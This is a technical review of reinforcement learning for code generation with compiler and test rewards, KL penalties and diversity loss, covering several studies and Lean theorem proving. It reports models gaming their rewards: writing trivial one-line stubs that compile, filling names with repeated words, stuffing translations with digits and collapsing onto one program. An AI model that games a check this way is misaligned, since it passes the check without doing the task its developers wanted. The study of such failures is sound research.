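The check reward reinforces accepted programs in the proportions the model currently writes them, so it never moves the model back toward the base model's proportions. The score reward increases A's lead. KL-DPG trains on the filtered model's proportions, regardless of what q writes.

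### What each rule did to the programs

Korbak and colleagues tracked nine measures during training but reported the results only in plots, without final values, so the table shows the direction of each change but not its size. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts held-out human code, and lower values mean better prediction. Style errors are violations of PEP8, the Python style guide.

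| Measure | Check reward | Score reward | KL-DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | rises quickly by a large margin | flat at first, then reaches 100% | rises steadily |
| KL(p*‖π), distance from the filtered model | large rise | large rise | falls |
| KL(π‖a), drift | large rise | large rise | some drift, as any gain in validity requires |
| Length in characters | much shorter | shorter | slightly shorter |
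| Syntax-tree nodes | far fewer | fewer | slightly fewer |
| Diversity scores (Distinct-1, Self-BLEU-5) | seem to improve | reveal the collapse | about the same as the base model |
| Variety of tokens across 1,000 samples | large loss | extreme loss | many rare tokens remain |
| Perplexity | plotted only | worse | slightly better |
| Style errors per character | plotted only | plotted only | slightly fewer |

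The study's appendix shows random samples from each model. Of the 14 functions from the model rewarded only for code that compiles, 11 have a one-line body, such as `return self._peer`. None of the 14 contains a syntax error.

Short functions compile more often because they offer fewer chances for a mistake, but this only partly explains why the check reward shortened the code. The filtered model favors short functions for the same reason, yet KL-DPG, which aims at the filtered model, shortened the code only slightly. The rest of the explanation is probably what a network can easily learn. In the earlier example, half of the base model's functions are short, and 80 percent of those compile, compared with 32 percent of the long ones. The filtered model keeps every function that compiles, so 71 percent of its functions are short. A network can't check whether each function compiles, though.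 Suppose it can learn only how often to stop early. Under the check reward, its best policy is to write only short functions, which raises validity from 56 to 80 percent, and the reward doesn't penalize it for losing the long functions that compile. Under KL-DPG, the same network does best by matching the filtered model's 71 percent, which preserves long functions but raises validity to only 66 percent.

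The standard diversity scores don't capture this loss because they depend on length. Distinct-1 measures how seldom tokens repeat within a sample, and a one-line function has little room for repetition. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much different samples share token sequences, and short functions contain few sequences to compare. Korbak and colleagues therefore also pooled 1,000 samples from each model and counted how often each token occurred. That count showed a large loss of variety under the check reward. It also depends partly on length, because a thousand one-line functions contain fewer tokens in total and so fewer rare ones.

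Under the score reward, every printed sample is the same function:

```python
def set_OwnerId(self,OwnerId):
    self.add_query_param('OwnerId',OwnerId)
```

This follows from the objective, because the average of P(y) under the policy is highest when the policy always writes the accepted program with the highest probability under the base model. In the five-program example, a model that writes only A has an average score of 0.28, while the filtered model has 0.23, so the filtered model is not the best policy for a reward built from its own probabilities. The most probable accepted program is likely to be short, since each extra token multiplies a program's probability by a factor below 1. This multiplication may also explain the slow start. A typical function scores almost zero, so the reward has little effect until the model happens to sample one of the few probable functions.

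The drift of a model that writes only one program is −ln a(y), where a(y) is the base model's probability of writing that program. If the base model wrote this function once in 10,000 samples, the drift would be 9.2 nats, about 16 times what full validity requires. Without a prompt, the collapsed model wrote only this function, which always compiled. But when Korbak and colleagues gave it the beginning of a function, such as `def close` or `def fit`, it wrote several different bodies, some of which did not compile.

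KL-DPG slightly lowered the model's perplexity on human-written code. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the compile signal helped the model fit its original training data, and the formula for p* supports this. Every held-out function compiles, so p* gives each one 1.79 times the probability that the base model does. For a function of 60 tokens, even a model that matched p* exactly would have only about 1 percent lower perplexity.

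KL-DPG also seems to have been far from the filtered model when training ended, since at least six of the 14 sample functions printed for it don't compile. The plots compare the three rules after equal numbers of updates, not at equal validity, and a smaller gain in validity requires less drift. That can account for part of KL-DPG's advantage, but it doesn't explain why KL(p*‖π) fell under KL-DPG and rose under both REINFORCE rules even as their validity improved.

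### Completing a function from its signature

The original method could not handle prompts. Each prompt has its own validity rate, so A₁ is no longer a single constant that can be absorbed into the step size. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues solved this in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) with conditional DPG (CDPG), which estimates the rate separately for each prompt.

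In each round, CDPG draws 32 prompts and samples 64 programs for each from the current policy. It averages the weights P(y)/π(y) over the 64 programs to estimate the prompt's validity rate under the base model, then divides each weight by that average. At the start of training, a program that compiles has a weight of 10 if 10 percent of the samples for its prompt compile, and 1.25 if 80 percent do. Without the division, prompts for which the model already writes code that usually compiles would dominate the training.

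The prompts were Python function signatures (a function's name and arguments), with 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The base model was GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, which had already been trained on 85 gigabytes of code from GitHub. About 40 percent of the functions it generated compiled, and its functions averaged four violations of PEP8, Python's style guide. Korbak and colleagues trained one model to write functions that compile and another to write functions with no PEP8 violations. They never used the human-written function bodies, so any improvement came only from checking whether the generated functions met the constraint.

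The experiments compared CDPG with three other methods: REINFORCE with the compiler's verdict as the reward, a version of CDPG that uses one running average instead of a rate for each prompt, and a method that clips updates and includes a KL penalty. The penalty weight β started at 0.2 and was adjusted automatically to bring the model's drift toward 6.0. If that figure is in nats per function, it allows far more drift than the task needs, since a signature whose completions compile 40 percent of the time requires only 0.92 nats to reach 100 percent.

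CDPG raised the share of functions that compile from about 40 to about 65 percent and reduced the number of style violations. Its functions stayed close to the base model's in length and syntax-tree size. Training on style also made more functions compile, because many style violations are also syntax errors. The other final values appear only in plots. For a signature whose functions initially compile 40 percent of the time, reaching 65 percent requires a drift of at least 0.13 nats from the base model.

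The simpler version with a single running average did nearly as well on code but fell well behind on news summarization in the same study. Validity rates varied less between signatures than between news articles, so a constant was a better approximation for code.

REINFORCE again learned to write shorter functions, so the problem occurs even when the model is given a prompt. The method with the KL penalty failed differently, producing longer functions with smaller syntax trees. In several of its printed samples, a single variable name repeats one word dozens of times, as in `self.items_items_items_items`, and continues for many lines. Such a name is legal Python, and a parser treats it as one name however long it is. The next section discusses why a penalty for leaving the base model permits this.

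None of the samples printed for the style constraint shows such repetition. Functions with no style violations were probably rare at the start, so the method would have received little reward to learn from. Results from a translation task in the same study fit this explanation. The task required numbers to be written as digits, which the base model did in 0.6 percent of cases. The method with the KL penalty hardly moved from the base model, while CDPG reached 70 percent. REINFORCE met the constraint by filling its translations with strings of digits.

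Korbak and colleagues compared variety by counting tokens in 10,280 samples from each model. CDPG and its simpler version closely matched the base model's token frequencies, while the two reinforcement learning methods used fewer rare tokens. Token counts don't show whether two functions do the same thing in different ways, and neither Korbak study measured that kind of variety.

### What later systems added to the compiler's verdict

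Between 2022 and 2023, three groups built compiler feedback into larger training systems, and each added other signals to discourage trivial code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced CompCoder in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*. They noticed that a string of blanks compiles, and that a model completing a function can easily earn the reward if the code it is given compiles on its own.

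In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the last 25 tokens of Python functions and had the model fill them in. The reward was +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 otherwise, minus a KL penalty. They also set a minimum output length, counted blank output as a failure, and kept training the model on human code between rounds of reinforcement learning. They added a discriminator, a small network that predicts from the model's internal state whether code compiles. They trained it together with the model and used it at answer time to choose among the model's five most probable completions.

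| Version | Code that compiles | Similarity to the human ending |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeGPT, the starting point | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| With discriminator training | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| With both | 83.14% | 64.43 |
| With discriminator training and selection among five | 81.96% | 65.24 |
| Full system | 94.48% | 64.53 |

Choosing among five candidates adds 11 points with reinforcement learning and 17 without it, so a good part of the final rate comes from selection rather than from a change in what the model tends to write. The comparison never removes the KL penalty or the minimum length, so it can't show which of them kept the model from writing trivial code. The similarity score, based on single-character edits between the output and the human ending, hardly changes. This rules out a collapse into blanks, but the score uses only one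 output per prompt, so it can't detect a loss of variety between samples.

In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe PPOCoder, which adds two terms to the compiler's reward of +1 or −1. Both terms compare the model's program with a known solution. The first is the share of subtrees in the solution's syntax tree that also appear in the program's. The second is the share of matching data-flow links, each of which connects a variable to one that supplies its value. PPOCoder also applies a KL penalty at every token.

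These terms change the optimal distribution. With a plain compile reward, that distribution leaves the relative probabilities of two compiling programs unchanged. Suppose one of them matches 90 percent of the solution's subtrees and 80 percent of its data-flow links, while the other matches 20 percent and 10 percent. With the added terms, their rewards are 2.7 and 1.3, and at β = 0.5 the first program's probability relative to the second rises by a factor of about 16. The model therefore moves toward one known solution, which discourages stubs but also penalizes valid programs that solve the task differently.

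PPOCoder trained a CodeT5 model with 220 million parameters to complete the last 25 tokens of a function, and the share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14 to 97.68 percent. The share that exactly matched the human-written ending barely changed, from 42.61 to 42.63 percent. In translation between six programming languages, the compile rate rose by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the target language.

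Shojaee and colleagues tested different combinations of reward components on Java-to-Python translation and reported the results in a plot without exact values. Rewarding only successful compilation, with a KL penalty, brought a small gain. Adding syntax-tree matching helped more than adding data-flow matching, and adding both worked best. When the compilation-only version was trained without the KL penalty, the compile rate fell markedly. The penalty therefore helped the model learn to write valid programs as well as protecting the style of its code, perhaps because a model that stays near its starting point keeps sampling sensible code.

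A third system, reinforcement learning from compiler feedback (RLCF), replaces a fixed measure of similarity with a second network. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) trained this network to tell human Java code from the model's code. If a program fails to compile, RLCF cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there, so the penalty falls near the mistake. If it compiles, the reward depends on how likely the second network is to classify it as the human solution. A KL penalty again keeps the model close to its starting point. Jain and colleagues reject a compiler-only reward because many ridiculous programs compile. They relied on a thought experiment and did not train a model that way, but the one-line functions of 2021 support their argument.

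After RLCF, each model was fine-tuned on basic Java exercises and tested on others. The share of single samples that compiled rose from 60.68 to 71.82 percent for a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and from 56.44 to 62.68 percent for a 770-million-parameter CodeT5 model. Pass@100 also rose, from 11.34 to 13.40 percent for CodeGen and from 9.27 to 16.49 percent for CodeT5. A severe loss of useful variety would have made such gains unlikely, but the extra fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much RLCF itself had changed the models.

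Continued ordinary training, without compiler feedback, produced about half of the improvement in compilation rate. When Jain and colleagues trained the models this way on the same kind of Java code, CodeGen reached 66.18 percent and CodeT5 reached 59.90 percent. CodeGen's pass@1 was slightly higher with this training than with RLCF (5.20 versus 5.08 percent). Continuing to train the discriminator during reinforcement learning, instead of keeping it fixed, made little difference. Jain and colleagues did not test RLCF without the discriminator, so the benefit of comparing with human code remains unmeasured.

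### Larger models and harder checks

The largest model that these five studies trained with compiler feedback had 1.5 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments about half of the starting model's code compiled. Larger models produce more code that compiles even without compiler training. In tests by Jain and colleagues, 72.74 percent of samples from a CodeGen model with 2.8 billion parameters compiled without such training, compared with 60.68 percent for the version with 350 million.

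A model has much less to learn from a syntax check if more of its code compiles before training. If 99 percent already compiles, removing the remaining failures requires only 0.01 nats of drift, and most GRPO groups of 16 samples would contain no failure to learn from. The size of the changes in these studies is therefore a poor guide to what a compile reward would do to a much stronger model.

The cause of the changes does not depend on model size. A binary reward gives every accepted program the same score, whether the verifier checks syntax or runs tests. The verifier determines which shortcuts earn the reward. A one-line stub passes a syntax check but will usually fail a good test suite, so rewarding test results removes the easiest way to shorten code. The model can still drift toward whichever kind of passing program is easiest for it to write.

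## Why can a penalty for leaving the base model still end in a few repeated programs?

A KL penalty strongly discourages a model from writing programs that the base model rarely writes, but only weakly discourages it from dropping programs that the base model writes often, because KL(π‖a) averages only over the trained model's own output. If a model writes only one group of programs and keeps their relative probabilities, KL(π‖a) is −ln of the base model's probability for the whole group. This is 0.69 nats if the group makes up half of the base model's output, and about 6 nats if it makes up 1/400.

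In a 2022 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, the trained model wrote variable names with one word repeated dozens of times, probably because the penalty did little to prevent it. They set the penalty to target a drift of 6.0 from the base model. If that is in nats per function, a model could meet the target while writing nothing but the kind of function the base model produces once in 400 attempts. Each repetition also adds little drift, because after `items_items_items` a language model usually gives another `_items` a high probability.

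In theory, even a small penalty should preserve variety among the accepted programs, because the optimum keeps them in the base model's proportions for every β above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) similarly argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. But a nonzero probability can be negligible, such as 10⁻⁴³, and a real training run may not reach the optimum.

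### When a network cannot represent the filtered model

Dymetman explains the collapse by comparing the policies that a network can actually reach. For two policies π and π′ with validity rates μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · ( KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a) )

As β shrinks, the second term approaches zero and the policy with the higher validity rate scores higher, even if it is much further from the base model. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them valid. The drift figures in the table can be calculated from the probabilities.

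| Output | Verifier | Base model | Filtered model | Spread policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.05 |
| 2 | accepts | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.409 | 0.05 |
| 3 | accepts | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.335 | 0.88 |
| 4 | rejects | 0.25 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| 5 | rejects | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Validity | | 0.50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Drift, in nats | | 0 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.22 |

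At β = 0.1, the spread policy scores 0.886 and the narrow one 0.858. The narrow policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, and at β = 0.01 it scores 0.968 against 0.926. The filtered model would score higher than both, with 0.993 at β = 0.01, so the argument holds only if the network can't represent the filtered model.

Statisticians call a family of models misspecified if it does not contain the target. To see why a network might be unable to match the filtered model, consider how that model chooses its next token:

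p*(token | text so far) = a(token | text so far) × V(text with the token) / V(text so far)

Here V is the chance that the verifier accepts the program if the base model writes the rest. To reproduce p* exactly, a network has to compute this chance at every token. For a syntax check, that partly means tracking open brackets. For a test suite, it means predicting whether a half-written program will be correct. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some base models and simple verifiers, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model. Memorizing one accepted program is far easier, because the network only has to learn one token for each position.

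Dymetman concludes that a small β tends to push training toward a few accepted outputs, and describes this as a qualitative prediction. The formula above is exact, but no proof shows that the most valid policies a large network can reach concentrate on a few programs, or that training finds those policies. If a network could reach 99.9 percent validity while writing thousands of different programs, the objective would not push it to write fewer.

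### An experiment with 27 possible outputs

Dymetman tested the idea on a model small enough to calculate exactly. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, giving 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts as valid the nine sequences whose first and last tokens are equal, such as 020. In the base model, each token's probabilities depend on all the tokens before it, and are randomly chosen and mildly uneven. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35 percent of the time.

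The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one just before it. It can't represent the filtered model because it can't use the first token to choose the last. Dymetman used gradient ascent to maximize reward minus KL penalty for a range of β. The table gives a lower bound on validity, found by adding up the listed sequences, alongside the validity of an unrestricted model at the optimum.

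| 1/β | Validity | Validity of an unrestricted model | Entropy (nats) | Equally likely sequences with the same entropy | Most frequent sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 37% | 80% | 2.52 | 12.4 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | at least 97% | 98.8% | 1.10 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | at least 99% | 99.99% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
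| 100 | at least 99.6% | 100% | 0.04 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |
| Filtered model | 100% | | about 2.0 | 7.4 | all nine valid sequences |

At 1/β = 5, the policy mostly copies the previous token, which is one way for a bigram model to make the first and last tokens match. At 1/β = 10, it almost always writes 000.

Dymetman also looked for the bigram models closest to the filtered model, and found some much closer than the collapsed policy. The lowest KL(p*‖π) is 1.02 nats, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed policy, and the lowest total variation distance is about 0.37, compared with 0.67. But the model with the lowest KL(p*‖π) produces valid output only 39 percent of the time, barely more than the base model, so few developers would choose it. Unlike a real network, which starts training as the base model, a bigram model can't represent the base model exactly.

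Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At 1/β = 50, average validity was 99.6 percent and average entropy was 0.23 nats. The entropy varied between base models, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some policies probably kept more than one sequence.

The limits of the bigram model explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model that is always valid can write at most three different sequences, one for each middle token. One such set is 000, 111 and 222, which together have about 51 percent of the probability under the filtered model. Writing these three in the base model's proportions requires a drift of about −ln(0.35 × 0.51) = 1.7 nats. Writing only 000 is no more valid and requires more drift, so the three-sequence policy scores higher at every positive β, and a bigram model can match it as closely as desired. The bigram model's limits therefore explain why the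 policy dropped from nine sequences to three, but the drop from three to one must come from the path that training took.

Dymetman found further evidence for this by removing the restriction and training a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. The policy still collapsed when β was small, but starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

A short calculation suggests why the path matters. Suppose each output has its own adjustable weight, the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these weights, and training follows the exact gradient of the validity rate. Then for two accepted outputs

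rate of change of ln( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ) = (1 − μ) · ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) )

When two outputs both earn a reward of 1, the more probable one pulls further ahead until validity reaches 100 percent. The KL penalty pushes the policy back toward the base model's proportions, but its effect on an output's weight is proportional to β and to that output's current probability, so it can barely restore an output that has become rare. A moderate β at the start prevents outputs from becoming rare while validity is still rising fast. A real network shares its weights among outputs, so the formula is only a guide to how it behaves.

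*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterforce that developers have to tune carefully. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the model's current probability of producing that output. This removes the advantage of outputs that are already common and moves the model toward probabilities proportional to reward. With a binary reward, all accepted outputs would become equally likely.

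### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖p_β), where p_β is the tilted distribution. This averages over the programs the policy writes, so it penalizes the policy heavily for writing programs that are rare in the target but only lightly for leaving out common ones. Forward KL, KL(p*‖π), averages over the target, so it heavily penalizes the policy for missing a kind of program, but penalizes rejected programs only because they take probability away from accepted ones.

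A mode is a cluster of probable outputs, such as solutions that use a loop or solutions that use recursion. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because a policy that can't match the whole target may get the lowest reverse KL by putting most of its probability on one mode. They call forward KL mass-covering because the same policy would get the lowest forward KL by spreading its probability over all the modes, even if it also wrote some programs that fail.

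The α-divergences range continuously from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Kruszewski and colleagues compare three policies on an example with three outputs, which in the table stand for a correct loop, a broken program and a correct recursion. The filtered model writes each correct program half the time.

| Policy (loop, broken, recursion) | Validity | Forward KL (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
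|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

Lower values are better. Under forward KL, the balanced policy scores best, even though a third of its programs are broken, and the policy that has almost stopped using loops scores by far the worst. At α = 0.99, the score depends almost entirely on validity, and the two lopsided policies score nearly the same. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a part for rejected outputs and a part for wrong proportions among accepted ones. At α = 0.99, the rejected outputs account for 10.0 of the 10.3 in the second row. Raising α toward 1 therefore has much the same effect as lowering β toward zero.

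Their training method, α-DPG, replaces the verifier's reward with a pseudo-reward that depends on how often the policy already writes a program:

R(y) = min( (p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M ), with M = 10

The method takes the pseudo-reward of sample y, subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other samples for the same prompt, and multiplies ∇ ln π(y) by the result.

| Sampled program | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
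|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, ten times too common | −0.90 | −0.68 | −0.002 |
| Accepted, as common as in p* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, a quarter as common as in p* | +3 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Accepted, a hundredth as common as in p* | +10 (99 before clipping) | +9 | +0.005 |
| Rejected | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Setting α = 0 gives KL-DPG, the method that kept Python functions close to the base model. An accepted program that is ten times too common then has almost as low a pseudo-reward as a rejected one. With α = 0.999, all accepted programs have almost the same pseudo-reward, about 1 above that of rejected programs, which is nearly REINFORCE with a binary reward.

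The limit M keeps a few rare programs from dominating an update. Without it, training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. But it also means that, at α = 0, a program that is a hundred times too rare gets no higher pseudo-reward than one that is eleven times too rare. Like CDPG, α-DPG estimates the base model's validity rate on each prompt from the samples it uses for the update, and here there are only four. Estimating the rate from 128 base-model samples instead had no clear benefit.

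### Coverage and precision in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 problems known to be solvable, keeping 200 for testing. Training ran for 200 steps with 512 proofs per step. They measured precision as pass@1 and coverage as pass@256.

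GRPO here does not divide by the standard deviation and, unless noted, has no KL penalty. RLOO, ReMax and GPG are other reinforcement learning methods without a critic.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
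| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO raised pass@1 by almost 15 points but solved 11 fewer of the 200 test problems within 256 attempts than the starting model, which overtook it at about 16 attempts per problem. With α = 0.25, α-DPG solved 15 more problems than GRPO within 256 attempts, but its pass@1 was 8 points lower. Which model is better depends on how many attempts a user can run per problem.

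Small differences in coverage mean little here, because each problem counts for half a point. Pass@256 falls by 4.5 points between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, then rises by 2 points at α = 0.98, which looks more like noise than an effect of α. The advantage over other methods that protect variety is also modest. The bonus for unlikely proofs gives about the same result as α = 0.9, and α = 0 covers only two more problems than GRPO with a KL penalty, with precision about one point higher.

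The proofs also became less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues counted tactics, the commands that break a proof goal into simpler ones. The entropy of the tactics fell from 2.81 nats in the starting model to 1.64 under GRPO, but only to 2.65 with α = 0.25. On one problem they examined closely, GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times.

The experiment doesn't test Dymetman's prediction about small penalties, because most of the reinforcement learning runs had no penalty. The run with β = 0.1 kept its coverage, but it was probably far from its optimum. At that β, almost all of the optimal model's outputs would be valid, even on hard problems, but only 60.7 percent of this run's outputs on the test problems were. The penalty may have preserved variety mainly by slowing the training down. Kruszewski and colleagues note that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one starting model, and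 they leave code generation to future work.

### Is the divergence to blame, or the target?

Kruszewski and colleagues hold that the filtered model is a sound target and that variety disappears because of the divergence used to approach it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the target itself often lacks variety, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model.

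GX-Chen and colleagues first object to the usual account of mode-seeking. A bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks does settle on one peak under reverse KL and spread over both under forward KL, but a bell curve has only two adjustable numbers. When they gave the model a separate probability for every outcome, fitting with either form of KL reproduced both peaks. They regard large language models as similarly flexible, whereas Dymetman and Kruszewski and colleagues assume that the network's limits matter.

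Their argument about the target begins with the ratio of two outputs at the optimum:

ln( p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂) ) = ln( a(y₁)/a(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If both outputs pass, the last term is zero, so a correct program that the base model writes 15 times less often than another stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the base model's ratio of the better output's probability to the other's by about 10⁴³. Code rewards can create such gaps by giving partial credit or adding a small bonus for style. At the same β, a bonus of only 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000.

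Reversing the KL penalty to β · KL(a‖π) changes the optimum but doesn't solve the problem. Each output's probability becomes proportional to a(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so equally rewarded programs still keep the base model's ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty is not, in general, the same as minimizing forward KL to any fixed target, so it differs from using α-DPG with α = 0. This distinction affects existing results too, because GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that some GRPO implementations may have estimated forward KL by accident.

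Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Among the accepted samples for a prompt, it takes the one that the base model finds most probable, z, as an anchor, and gives every accepted sample y the reward

r(z) + β · ( ln a(z) − ln a(y) )

In the earlier example, the accepted programs A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.28, 0.21 and 0.07. At β = 0.5, their rewards become 1, 1.14 and 1.69. The increases exactly cancel the differences in base probability, so the optimum gives all three programs the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

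Equal shares are a questionable goal for code. Any correct program has countless variants with pointless comments or unused variables, and the base model rightly gives most of them low probability. If the base model gives each token a probability of 0.95, adding 300 tokens lowers ln a(y) by about 15.4 and raises the reward by 15.4β. This bonus is 7.7 at β = 0.5, far more than the reward for passing the tests, but only 0.015 at β = 0.001.

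The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. By that standard, a filtered model that writes one solution 15 times as often as another has already collapsed, while by the standard of Kruszewski and colleagues it has kept all the variety it could. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also takes a less one-sided position in its 2026 abstract, where the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

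The target can't explain why a trained model becomes narrower than the filtered model. In the 27-sequence experiment, the filtered model spreads over nine sequences, but the trained policy produced only one. In Lean, a filtered model would solve on the first attempt every problem that the starting model can solve at all, yet GRPO lost 11 problems. GX-Chen and colleagues describe perfectly optimized policies, so their theory doesn't rule out such losses. It explains why a correct solution that was rare before training would remain rare even after perfect training.

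The choice of divergence also matters in practice. In the Lean experiments, lowering α from 0.999 to 0.25 raised coverage by 7 points with the same target. The gain could come from a different optimum within the network's limits or from a different path through training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible.

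## How far do models trained on test results move, and which settings change it?

Batjargal and Tomuro measured drift in several training runs that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. GRPO with rewards from running the code moved the model only slightly. Adding supervised training on the same samples moved it much further but did not make it better at new problems.

The model was trained on up to 311 problems from MBPP and tested on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 Python problems. Training changed only an adapter, a set of added weights about 1 percent the size of the model. The reward was graded rather than binary.

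The supervised training taught the model two extra tasks. In the repair task, the model saw a failing program with its error message and learned to write a correct one. The target was a passing sample from the same batch, or the solution supplied with MBPP if the batch had none. In the comparison task, the model saw a passing and a failing program and learned to name the better one with a single letter. In the long runs, repair had twenty times the weight of comparison.

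The short runs in the table lasted three rounds on 200 problems, and the long runs lasted five or six rounds on all 311.

| Run | KL penalty β | Weight of supervised training | KL from the starting model | Training pass rate | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 0 | | 79.6% |
| Short, GRPO only | not given | 0 | 0.0011 | 63.9% | 80.5% |
| Short, GRPO and supervised | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0941 | 65.8% | 77.3% |
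| Short, GRPO and supervised | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0136 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Long, GRPO only, round 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0023 | 64.9% | 81.6% |
| Long, GRPO only, round 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0024 | 67.2% | 79.6% |
| Long, GRPO and supervised, round 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 59.3% | 79.9% |
| Long, GRPO and supervised, round 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0822 | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| Long, GRPO and supervised, round 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0957 | 69.6% | 77.4% |

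The HumanEval differences are too small to rank the runs. Batjargal and Tomuro used a single random seed, and a gap of 2 to 4 points is only three to seven problems. The GRPO-only run lost two points between rounds 4 and 5 even though its KL barely changed. On the held-out MBPP problems, pass@1 went from 63.4 percent to 63.6 percent (GRPO only) and 62.8 percent (with supervised training) after round 5, so the rising pass rate on the training problems did not indicate progress on new ones.

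The drift figures differ far more, but no two runs with supervised training differ in only one setting. In the short runs, drift fell to a seventh when β doubled and the weight of the supervised training fell by 70 percent, and either change could explain the drop. In the long runs, the run with the stronger penalty drifted more. The penalty can't have caused the extra drift, so it must come from the supervised phase. But that phase also added update steps, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not train a GRPO-only model for the same number of steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of more training.

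The supervised training also shortened the model's solutions, from 185 tokens in round 1 to 95 in round 5 and 86 in round 6. Solutions stayed near 180 tokens with GRPO alone. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the one-letter answers in the comparison task trained the adapter to produce short output. The repair targets may matter more, since they had most of the weight, but no run used either task alone.

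### What the drift amounts to per program

Batjargal and Tomuro do not say whether these KL figures are per token or per program, but the pass rates suggest that they are probably per token. Raising the pass rate requires a minimum amount of drift. In round 1 of the run with supervised training, when the model had barely moved, 59.3 percent of its training samples passed. The GRPO-only run reached 67.2 percent in round 5. Going from 59.3 to 67.2 percent takes at least 0.013 nats per program, more than five times the reported 0.0024.

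This argument assumes that both runs started from about the same pass rate, and that the pass rates and the KL were measured on programs sampled in the same way. It holds for any form of reward, because the minimum KL applies to any policy with a given pass rate. It also holds however the gains were spread over the problems, because an uneven spread can only raise the minimum.

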